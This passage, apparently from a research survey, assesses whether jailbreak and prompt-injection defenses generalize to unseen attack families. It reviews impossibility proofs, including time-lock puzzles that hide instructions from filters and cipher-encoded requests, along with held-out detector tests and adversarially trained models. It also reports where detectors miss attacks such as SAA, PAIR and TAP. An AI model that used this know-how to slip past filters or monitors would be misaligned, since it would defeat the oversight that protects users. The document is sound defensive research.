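The joint error, λ, is large when no single rule works for both old and new attacks. For example, a detector that reads only the input and cannot decode a cipher cannot tell harmful messages in that cipher from harmless ones, and training it on more role-play examples would not help. Ben-David and colleagues note that if λ is large, training on the source data alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target. Developers also cannot measure λ without labeled examples of the new family, which they lack if nobody has invented it yet.

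*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) replaces the fixed target distribution with an attacker who picks the most damaging change to each input. Its bound depends on how far such changes can move the features the model computes. To apply the bound to an unknown attack, developers need a rule that links feature changes under known attacks to those under new ones. But asking whether such a rule holds is much the same as asking whether performance on known attacks predicts performance on new ones.

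### Proofs that some defenses must fail

Several papers each prove that some class of defenses cannot stop every attack. These proofs concern the worst case and do not estimate how often attacks from a new family will succeed. How far they apply to deployed systems depends on their assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider safety training that makes an unwanted behavior rare without removing it. They describe the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one. Text typical of the bad component makes the model give that component more weight, and each such sentence multiplies its odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how distinguishable the two components are. Some prompt of about

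(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences then brings the model's average behavior score within ε of the bad component's level, or below it.

Because the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, making the behavior much rarer adds little protection. If α is two in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Making α a million times smaller raises the length to 3.8 sentences. Both parameter values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

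The proof requires the bad component to remain bad after any prompt and to stay distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. Real models may not divide into two such components. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its text as prompts for the original model. A few sentences shifted the original model's behavior, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. But the behaviors they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are quite different from giving dangerous technical help. The theorem is also about a model without a detector, and a detector might well flag a prompt full of the unwanted behavior.

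In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine filters that judge text by its meaning. They first apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behavior is permitted. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that is usually right, or one that blocks whatever it cannot judge and so produces more false positives.

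Their second result applies to outputs of limited length. If a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, then any permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the output and has no information about which codes the user can reverse must therefore allow everything or block everything.

This standard is very strict, since it makes an innocent sentence suspect if anyone could conceivably decode it into something harmful. The assumption about models' abilities was also doubtful in 2023, because models often made mistakes when transforming text. It is more realistic for current models that can use programming tools, and ciphers were the most common technique in the expert jailbreak collection described earlier. The strict result does not apply to a filter that reads the input and output together, and Glukhov and colleagues did not analyze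 detectors that read a model's internal activity.

They also describe users who request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. This requires the user to know how the pieces fit together. If the safeguards are meant to allow each request, none is a jailbreak, so a system with an attack success rate of zero could still contribute to the harm.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a filter has much less computing time than the model it guards. This is often true, because developers want filters to use little computation. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides an encrypted instruction in the random choices made in writing an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle,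 recover the instruction and follow it, while the filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built it for the proof and acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived, since it searches its input for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. No filter of this kind can protect every possible model, but one may still protect a particular model that doesn't behave this way. Ball and colleagues reply that apparently artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before, including a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not show that ordinary training produces models with this weakness.

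They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing time than the model. This result applies only where harm is hard to recognize, so it has little bearing on outputs that a competent reader can easily identify as dangerous. They conclude more broadly that safety cannot rest on filters that lack access to the model's internals, which leaves open how well detectors with that access can perform.

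*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer result about prompt injection defenses that rewrite an input before the model reads it. Its computer-checked proofs show that such a defense cannot make every output strictly safe if it leaves safe inputs unchanged and always rewrites similar inputs in similar ways. Inputs on the boundary of the safe region have safe neighbors that the defense must leave unchanged, so it must leave those boundary inputs unchanged too.

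By itself, this shows only that some borderline inputs remain borderline. To prove that clearly unsafe inputs also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need the further condition that risk rises faster near the boundary than the rewriting can reduce it. The main theorem also treats prompts as points in a connected space, whereas real text changes in discrete steps. The theorem does not apply to safety training, output filters or detectors that reject an input, which are the main defenses against jailbreaks.

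## Detectors tested on datasets and families they never saw

Detectors are easier than most defenses to test on unfamiliar attacks. Many train in minutes, so researchers can leave some attacks out of the training data, retrain, and count how many of those attacks the detector flags.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activity which jailbreaks would succeed. Probes that were accurate on familiar attack methods often failed on methods left out of training. Several studies from 2026 go further by leaving out whole datasets, fixing the false positive rate, or adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

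### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plainly worded harmful requests, prompt injections hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless ones include company emails and ordinary instructions.

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Fomin fitted a logistic regression to the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message. The regression multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to score how likely the prompt is to be malicious.

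In an ordinary test, researchers shuffle all the prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest, so every dataset contributes to both parts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, leaving 17 rounds.

The main measure is AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912, the score mentioned earlier, on unfamiliar datasets. The harmless prompt therefore outscored the attack 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test and 8.8% of the time on unfamiliar datasets, 22 times as often.

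Fomin repeated the comparison on Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models. The ordinary test gave an AUC above 0.99 every time. Leaving datasets out lowered the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across the four models, with the largest drop on the smallest model. A more flexible classifier did not help. When a small neural network replaced the logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored only 0.841 on unfamiliar datasets.

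Part of the drop may arise because Fomin calculated AUC by pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ. But accuracy also fell on each of the six datasets that came with their own test portions, by 1.2 to 25.4 points, when the detector had not trained on the same source.

The results varied greatly between datasets. At a fixed threshold, the held-out detector caught 98.9% of the injections in one collection of tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. It classified 78.6% of one jailbreak dataset correctly and 55.8% of another. The results also depended on the language model. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the tool-output injections, while the Llama probe caught almost all of them.

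### Learning a dataset's style

One likely reason for the drop is that datasets differ in style. Eleven of the 17 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector can classify their prompts just by recognizing which dataset they came from. If all the emails in the training data are harmless, for example, a detector could learn to treat email formatting as a sign of safety and then miss injections hidden in emails in a new dataset.

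Fomin found that the sources are easy to recognize. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset from the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% when Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept.

Fomin also used these features to look for shortcuts, counting a feature as a shortcut if its weight in the detector fell by more than half when a dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. Stricter and looser cutoffs gave between 14% and 56% on Llama.

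However, deleting the 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop. Single-class datasets cannot fully explain it either, because performance still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

Fomin then tried seven remedies, most of them standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on the source of its data.

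| Remedy | Change in performance on unfamiliar datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize the detector if its internal features reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
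| Delete the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to recovering 8 points. The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions, which raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on the tool-output injections by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to identify attacks too, so a developer cannot simply delete it without making some attacks harder to detect.

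### Leaving out a whole category

Leaving one dataset out of training doesn't necessarily test a detector on a new family of attacks, because the remaining datasets may contain the same kinds. In an appendix, Fomin left out every dataset in a category at once. The table compares the share of prompts classified correctly in the two tests.

| Category tested | Only the tested dataset left out | Whole category left out |
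|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, AUC was 2.8 points lower when Fomin left out whole families than when Fomin left out single datasets. Most of the drop came from harmful requests, whose two datasets closely resemble each other. For jailbreaks, including another jailbreak dataset in the training data raised AUC by only one point.

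This suggests that the other jailbreak dataset had taught the detector little about the one being tested. It could also mean that detectors transfer easily to new families, but that seems less likely when accuracy was only about 70%. Results also varied more between datasets within a category than between categories. The spread within a category was 23 points for jailbreaks, 36 for indirect injections and 48 for harmful requests. A developer who had trained on one jailbreak dataset could truthfully report that jailbreaks were covered, but that would be little help in predicting how the detector would do on another jailbreak dataset.

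The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of new jailbreak families. Fomin's jailbreak category contains only two datasets, and at least two of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks. If those mixed datasets stayed in the training data, the detectors were still trained on some jailbreaks. The categories are also broad. Role-play and ciphers both count as jailbreaks, so the experiment cannot show whether a detector trained on one would catch the other.

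### A near-perfect result on unseen families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for AdvGuard, its detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden system prompt. Extracting the prompt is a different goal from jailbreaking.

AdvGuard links each query in a session to the most similar earlier query if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request produces a growing network of linked queries. A classifier then labels the network as an attack or as harmless, using only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the text of the queries.

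The team trained this classifier on three attack families and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until each family had been held out once. It caught 99.9% of attacks in one family and all of them in the other three, for a reported average of 99.98%, with no false positives.

The harmless data made this test easier. Nayan and colleagues split a single pool of harmless prompts into training, validation and test portions, so only the attacks were unfamiliar. When Fomin left all the purely harmless datasets out of training, the false positive rate on them rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. AdvGuard's false positive rate was also higher, at 1.3% to 3.4%, in separate tests that mixed attacks into multi-turn conversations. People often ask several related questions in a conversation, and these are linked much as an attacker's prompts are.

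All four families also generate many related queries with the same goal, which is the one similarity that matters to this classifier. One paraphrases extraction requests, one optimizes them automatically, one uses a trained AI agent to write them, and one mutates existing prompts. In another experiment, a simple filter based on the total similarity within each network raised detection from 69% to 100% before the team added the graph classifier. The arrangement of the links also matters, since a classifier that received only summary figures averaged 40% accuracy on other data. But a family that differs in wording can still produce a very familiar network.

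A harder test would leave out an attack that differs in the property AdvGuard measures, such as one that extracts the prompt with a single query. The graph classifier would not examine this attack because it acts only on networks of at least 30 queries, so AdvGuard would have to rely on a separate component that checks each query individually. Whether a family is new in a useful sense therefore depends on the detector as well as the taxonomy.

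Four families is also a very small sample. Four successes are consistent with up to 53% of new families getting through, by the same formula that gave an upper bound of 22% for 12 families.

### Detection at an acceptable false positive rate

Another drawback of AUC is that it averages over every possible false positive rate, including rates that no service could accept. Fomin's detector caught 71.2% of jailbreaks in datasets it wasn't trained on while flagging 6.8% of harmless prompts. With stricter thresholds, it caught 55.6% of jailbreaks while flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts, and 20.4% while flagging 0.4%.

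In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals. The tests covered four models and 12 jailbreak families. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmless prompts and 800 malicious ones taken from collections of harmful requests. Its training data included none of the 12 jailbreak families.

On Llama 2, how well this probe appeared to generalize depended on which harmless prompts the team used to set its threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, the probe caught 95.4% of jailbreaks on average, but it also flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. When the team reset the threshold using real users' prompts, the detection rate fell to 70.5%. Allowing only 1% false positives reduced it to 36.3%.

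The other language models show a similar pattern. All the thresholds in this table come from real users' prompts, and the figures are averages over the 12 unseen families.

| Language model | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

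The 41.6% for Llama 3 was the best average that any of the four detectors achieved at 1%.

Thresholds set on curated prompts are too low for real use because curated prompts tend to score lower than what people actually type. Other detectors had the same problem. MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with reference examples at each layer, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts when its thresholds were set for 5% false positives on Dolly's curated prompts.

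Averages also hide families that a detector misses almost completely. One of the 12 families, SAA, adds a machine-optimized string to a prompt template. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11.4% of its prompts at the 5% setting. This happened because SAA prompts received very similar scores, higher than those of most harmless prompts but mostly just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them, while raising the measured false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts despite an AUC of 0.918.

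Of the 16 pairings of a detector with a language model, 11 had such a blind spot, meaning at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%.

### Covering one family at the expense of others

The obvious fix when MTK misses SAA is to add SAA examples to its reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They reset the threshold each time to allow 5% false positives.

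| Language model | SAA detected, control | SAA detected, after adding SAA examples | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, after adding SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 2, the developer would cover one more family with no visible loss of detection. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, detection of the other families would fall by six or seven points. On Mistral, the change would slightly lower detection of SAA and ruin detection of everything else. Coverage would still rise by one family on all four models, including Mistral, where the detector would become much worse. Each figure averages only three versions of the reference data, and MTK's scoring method is unusual, so other detectors may behave differently.

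### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Harmless prompts can also be unfamiliar to a detector, and the clearest evidence comes from prompt injection. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three injection detectors and tested them on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. They wrote 600 of the prompts and selected the other 872 by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions.

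Shire and Kim's best detector scored 0.988 on the ordinary test by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, but it also flagged 31.4% of the harmless public prompts about these subjects. They chose prompts that would be hard to classify, so this rate is not an estimate for everyday traffic. It suggests, though, that the detector had partly learned to recognize a topic. A crude list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the same harmless prompts.

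Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for each detector over five training runs, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. In the run they examined, about a third of all the difficult prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1, far above any reasonable threshold.

Shire and Kim then added 419 difficult harmless examples to the training data. The best detector's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Training on as few as 100 added examples gave about the same result on the public prompts. The added examples resembled their own prompts, so the large gain was again on prompts similar to the training data, as in the *Rapid Response* experiment on attacks. Shire and Kim did not test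 whether examples resembling the public prompts would have helped.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate on familiar data can raise mostly false alarms. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in a thousand is an injection, only 7% of their best detector's flags would be correct.

### Rankings and confidence on unfamiliar data

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, provide some evidence against using tests on familiar attacks to choose the best detector. They trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts from three datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests and injections, then tested them on datasets from other sources.

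At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa caught 94.5% of attacks from familiar sources. It caught 52.2% of harmful requests from HarmBench in a test that also included ordinary instructions. These rates are somewhat optimistic because Akinrele and Gowda set the thresholds using harmless prompts from the test data.

The ranking of detectors also changed. On familiar sources, a simple model based on word frequencies had one of the lowest F1 scores, 0.595, compared with 0.954 for the best detectors. On a set that combined new injections with harmless lookalikes, the same model ranked first with 0.808. DeBERTa still had a higher average detection rate at 5% false positives, 60.0% against 54.5%, but its result depended heavily on which prompts it was trained on. Because the detectors had so little training data, these rankings may be less stable than those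 of commercial detectors.

An off-the-shelf injection detector had equally uneven results. On the set with harmless lookalikes, it caught 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, because many lookalikes scored at least as high as the attacks. On a larger and more conventional injection dataset, it caught more attacks at the same false positive rate than the leading detectors Akinrele and Gowda trained.

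If a detector gives unfamiliar attacks uncertain scores, a developer can send those cases to a human reviewer. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether three released injection detectors do this. Each detector outputs an estimated probability that the input is an attack. Biswas set a threshold for 1% false positives on a standard dataset, then kept it fixed on other kinds of data, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents.

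The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors were almost always confident that the attacks they missed were harmless, giving them an average attack probability of 1% or less. A reviewer who checked only borderline cases would therefore find few of the missed attacks.

Calibration error, the usual check on such probabilities, can conceal this. It measures how far predicted probabilities differ from actual frequencies, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. On a set of documents with hidden scams and misinformation, one detector had an error of only 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so the attacks could have added only about 0.07 to the overall error, even if the detector had given each one a probability of zero.

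### Attacks that were not aimed at the detector

The held-out tests described here are all static, meaning that nobody designed the attacks to evade the detector being tested. Fomin warns that a detector whose performance drops only slightly on unfamiliar datasets may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Tehabsim and colleagues assume an attacker who submits published prompts unchanged.

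This makes poor results more informative than good ones. If a detector misses 44% of an unfamiliar jailbreak dataset, as Fomin's did, attackers can get through without knowing the detector exists. A high detection rate is much weaker evidence about attackers who adapt. An average can also mislead when attackers choose their method. For MTK on Llama 3, average detection over the 12 families was 74.2% at the 5% setting, but SAA attacks got past the detector 99.8% of the time.

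## Defended models tested on attacks left out of training

A defended model only has to refuse the request inside an attack, whereas a detector has to recognize the attack itself. The same request can appear in a role-play, in a cipher or beside a string of gibberish, so defenses that change the model might transfer well to new families of attack. Some do and some don't, and much of the difference comes from how closely the test attacks resemble the training attacks and whether attackers adapt them to the defense.

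### Training against one attack

*HarmBench* (2024), the benchmark whose harmful requests Fomin's detector often missed, provided an early test with a defense called R2D2. R2D2 uses adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against the model while they train it. It trains against only one attack, the gradient-based string search GCG.

GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, so the team kept a pool of 180 attacks instead of starting from scratch each time. At each of 500 training steps, they picked eight attacks from the pool, improved them against the current model and trained the model on the results. The training lowered the probability of the harmful answer and raised the probability of a refusal. It also included ordinary conversations so that the model stayed useful. Every 50 steps, the team replaced a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks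 varied.

The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr, a model built from the same base without adversarial training. It shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | How it produces a prompt | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | Gradient search for a string | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient search for a string | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| PEZ | Gradient search for a string | 62.5% | 2.9% |
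| Human jailbreaks | Templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by a language model | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | The same, exploring several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Training on GCG made every attack less successful, but by very different amounts. Success fell by 92% for GCG, 18% for PAIR and 9% for TAP. On the 200 requests modeled on older benchmarks, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded on 76.5%, a weakness that a developer testing only gradient searches would have missed.

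Results on GCG, the training attack, also ranked defenses in the wrong order for other attacks. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, about six times its rate against R2D2, while TAP succeeded on 9.3% against Llama 2, less than a sixth of its rate against R2D2.

*HarmBench* attributes the weak results to attacks that differ from GCG, and suggests training on several diverse attacks. This explanation is incomplete, because human jailbreaks look nothing like GCG's gibberish and their success still fell by 79%. Feedback from the defended model seems to matter too. In two of the other attacks, a language model writes the prompts. The zero-shot version writes them without feedback, while the few-shot version reuses the attempts that came closest to working. Against Zephyr, they succeeded on similar shares of requests, 60.0% for zero-shot and 62.0%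 for few-shot. Against R2D2, the zero-shot version succeeded on 7.2% and the few-shot version on 43.5%.

PAIR and TAP also revise their prompts based on the target's replies, so their results reflect both an unfamiliar attack family and adaptation to the target. But feedback does not always help this much. AutoDAN also searches against the target model, and R2D2 cut its success by 77%.

### Training on plain requests alone

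*AttentionSwitch* seems to show the opposite. Its defended model rejected 96.44% of attacks after training on plainly worded harmful requests, and 96.58% after training on three jailbreak families. If that result held generally, developers would gain almost nothing by collecting more kinds of jailbreak.

The defense acts on attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier words while it processes the current one. It leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, selects 20% of the heads and makes each one's contribution stronger or weaker. The multiplier for a head is

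α = exp[log 5 × tanh(q·w/√d + b)].

Here q is the head's query, rescaled to a standard size. The query is a list of d numbers that determines what the head attends to. The model learns w and b during training. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier lies between 1/5 and 5. It changes how strongly a head contributes but not the direction of its output.

Training selects the heads and sets their multipliers at the same time. The target output for a harmful example is a refusal based on those the undefended model already gives, and for a harmless example it is the undefended model's own answer. The defense therefore extends the model's existing refusal behavior to more prompts.

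The next table gives average rejection rates over five models. Each defended version trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

| Harmful training prompts | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | All nine attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| 15 plain requests | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
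| 15 GCG attacks | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| Five of each | 99.7% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 92.3% | 96.6% |

Training on the mixture, which had the widest coverage, gave less protection against all nine attack types combined than training on human-written jailbreaks alone or GCG alone. It was even worse than training on plain requests at stopping human-written jailbreaks, although the mixture included them. DeepSeek, one of the five models, rejected 72.8% of these jailbreaks after training on the mixture, compared with 93.2% after training on plain requests.

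With so few training examples, these differences may partly be due to which prompts were chosen. The gap of 0.14 percentage points between plain requests and the mixture is too small to be meaningful, since repeating the mixture's training with three random seeds gave an average of 96.74%. Adding examples made a clearer difference than adding families. The average rose to 99.05% with 60 harmful prompts from the same three families.

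This is good evidence that the defense did not need to see each of these attacks. It is weaker evidence about new families, because the test attacks were similar. Six of the nine types use gradients to search for a string, and the harmful request mostly stays readable beside it. A model that learns to refuse the plain request more firmly may well refuse it with the string attached too. The test also left out ciphers, rare languages and long conversations as separate families. The automated attacks date from 2019 to 2023, so the designers of a 2026 defense knew all of them.

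Coverage also doesn't explain why other defenses did worse with the same training data. ASGuard, which rescales heads in a different way, rejected only 79.5% of attacks after training on the same three families. Ordinary fine-tuning rejected 96.1%, but it helpfully answered only 24.6% of harmless requests, compared with 97.7% for *AttentionSwitch*.

A separate test let GCG and PAIR develop their prompts against the defended model. For the version trained only on plain requests, GCG's success rate rose from 4.4% in the static test to 11.1%, and PAIR's rose from 6.2% to 18.5%. On DeepSeek, more than a quarter of both kinds of attack succeeded. The attack families and the defense were the same as before, so attacks that a defense mostly blocks in a static test can succeed two or three times as often when their prompts are adapted to the defended model.

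### Why defenses transfer between families

Attacks that look very different to a reader may have similar effects inside the model. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) report that the attacks they studied all work by removing the same direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the refusal feature. On this account, a persona and a string of gibberish both remove this feature, so developers can prepare a model for both attacks by training it to refuse even when the feature is missing.

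Comparisons of activations support the same conclusion. Researchers can measure the average change that each class of jailbreak causes in a model's activations when added to a harmful request. These changes tend to have similar directions across classes, and counteracting the change from one class can weaken attacks from another. Many jailbreaks seem to make the model represent the request as less harmful.

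Another reason to expect defenses to transfer to new attacks is that a jailbreak has to leave the request intelligible. To give useful help with a crime, the model must have information about that crime somewhere in its internal activity. A jailbreak can weaken the link between this information and the decision to refuse without erasing it, so a defense that responds to the information could catch attacks with new wording.

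None of this guarantees transfer, since R2D2 changed the model itself and still did poorly against PAIR and TAP. Timing also matters, because some requests might become recognizable only as the model works through its answer, for example when it decodes a cipher step by step. *AttentionSwitch* adjusts attention heads only while the model reads the prompt, which may be too early for such an attack.

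The claim of a universal mechanism also rests on a sample of known attacks, and a defense that targets a known internal feature gives attackers something specific to avoid. One such defense, Circuit Breakers, disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. Peng and colleagues report that people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

### Simulating attacks inside the model

If attacks produce similar internal states, developers could train on those states and skip the prompts. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, does this without using any examples of jailbreaks. Its training alternates between two steps:

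1. Start from the activations of a harmful request that the model refuses. Move them in various directions, which an algorithm finds without labeled attacks, to simulate the states that a successful jailbreak might cause.
2. Train a steering mechanism to push those simulated states back towards refusal while leaving the activations of harmless requests unchanged.

As the steering improves, the simulation has to find states that still defeat it. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six established jailbreak families. The defense was not trained on any of these families, so its coverage, as defined here, was zero. Low coverage therefore does not necessarily mean poor robustness.

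The paper measures a different kind of coverage, which is how much of the real jailbreaks' activation space the simulated jailbreaks also cover. This share grew during training, which may help explain why the defense improved. With this measure, researchers don't have to decide where one attack family ends and another begins. But they can calculate it only for jailbreaks they already have, and all six families were well known. If a new attack produced activations outside the simulated region, they could count it as uncovered only after someone had found it. "Mostly below 5%" also leaves room for exceptions, and an attacker who can choose among methods would use those.

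### Teaching a model to take attacks apart

The defense in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* works on the text of the prompt instead. Its designers analyzed 13 jailbreak techniques and derived 21 basic operations, such as replacing words or translating a passage. They then trained models on worked examples in which the model considers the prompt as a whole, checks suspicious parts for these operations, infers the user's real aim and refuses if it is harmful.

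This alone would limit the model to the operations on the list, so a second stage rewards it for looking beyond them. The model writes several analyses of each prompt. Each analysis earns one point for reaching the right answer and one for sound reasoning, and a program converts the total into a score relative to the other analyses. An analysis that names an operation not on the list also earns a bonus, which grows with the model's uncertainty about the words it used. The program caps each bonus at a fraction of the relative score's size, so no single invented operation can outweigh that score.

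The team tested the defense on four attacks they judged to be outside the list. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, these attacks succeeded between 88% and 94% of the time without the defense. With it, they succeeded between 2% and 6% of the time, compared with at most 1% for the three listed attacks. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 15.1% to 8.2%, so the improvement did not come from refusing more often in general.

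Much of the improvement seems to have come from the second stage. With the worked examples alone, two of the listed attacks succeeded 3% to 5% of the time and the unlisted ones 13% to 33%. Adding the second stage without the bonus lowered the success rates of the unlisted attacks to between 8% and 22%. The size of the further improvement from the bonus is less certain, because the table comparing these stages seems to repeat another model's figures for the complete method. The main results for Qwen2.5-7B are slightly worse than those figures but support the same conclusion.

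SafeDecoding, an older defense that steers the model's choice of words without using the list of operations, held the same four attacks to success rates between 8% and 11%. A defense can therefore achieve most of the drop from around 90% without analyzing how an attack is built, although the analysis roughly halved the remaining success rate.

In another experiment, the team chose two or three of five attack methods at random, trained on the operations those methods use, and tested on the other methods. The second stage helped against the methods left out. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which disguise a request as part of a larger task such as completing a program, transferred especially well, while training on PAIR and FlipAttack transferred less.

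Both pairs cover two of five methods, so coverage cannot explain the difference. The team attributes it to similarity, since the operations in ReNeLLM and CodeAttack resemble one that FunctionAttack uses to exploit a model's ability to call software functions. This resemblance also weakens the main result a little, because the team counted FunctionAttack among its four unseen attacks. All four were public before the defense appeared in August 2025. The main experiments also did not include an attacker who knew about the reasoning step and tried to mislead it.

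### Responding after a new attack appears

Peng and colleagues assume that some new jailbreaks will get through, and ask how well a developer can block a strategy after seeing one successful example. They protected three models with an input detector, Llama Guard 2, and attacked them with six strategies. For each strategy that worked, another language model summarized the example and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests.

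Peng and colleagues compared five ways to use these imitations. Four were having a program write text patterns to block, training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts, showing the detector the most similar known attacks, and adding a protective reminder to the user's message. The fifth, fine-tuning the detector itself on the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts, worked best. They then set the threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

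Fine-tuning produced the reductions mentioned earlier, more than 240-fold for familiar versions of the strategies and more than 15-fold for altered ones. Of every 1,000 familiar attacks that succeeded before fine-tuning, about four would still succeed, compared with 64 of every 1,000 altered ones. Text patterns also did well on familiar versions, but they lost much more of their benefit on altered ones than fine-tuning did.

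Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", which might suggest new families. The details show how close they were to the training examples.

| Strategy | Version used in training | Altered version used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | Adds misspellings, random characters and translated words |
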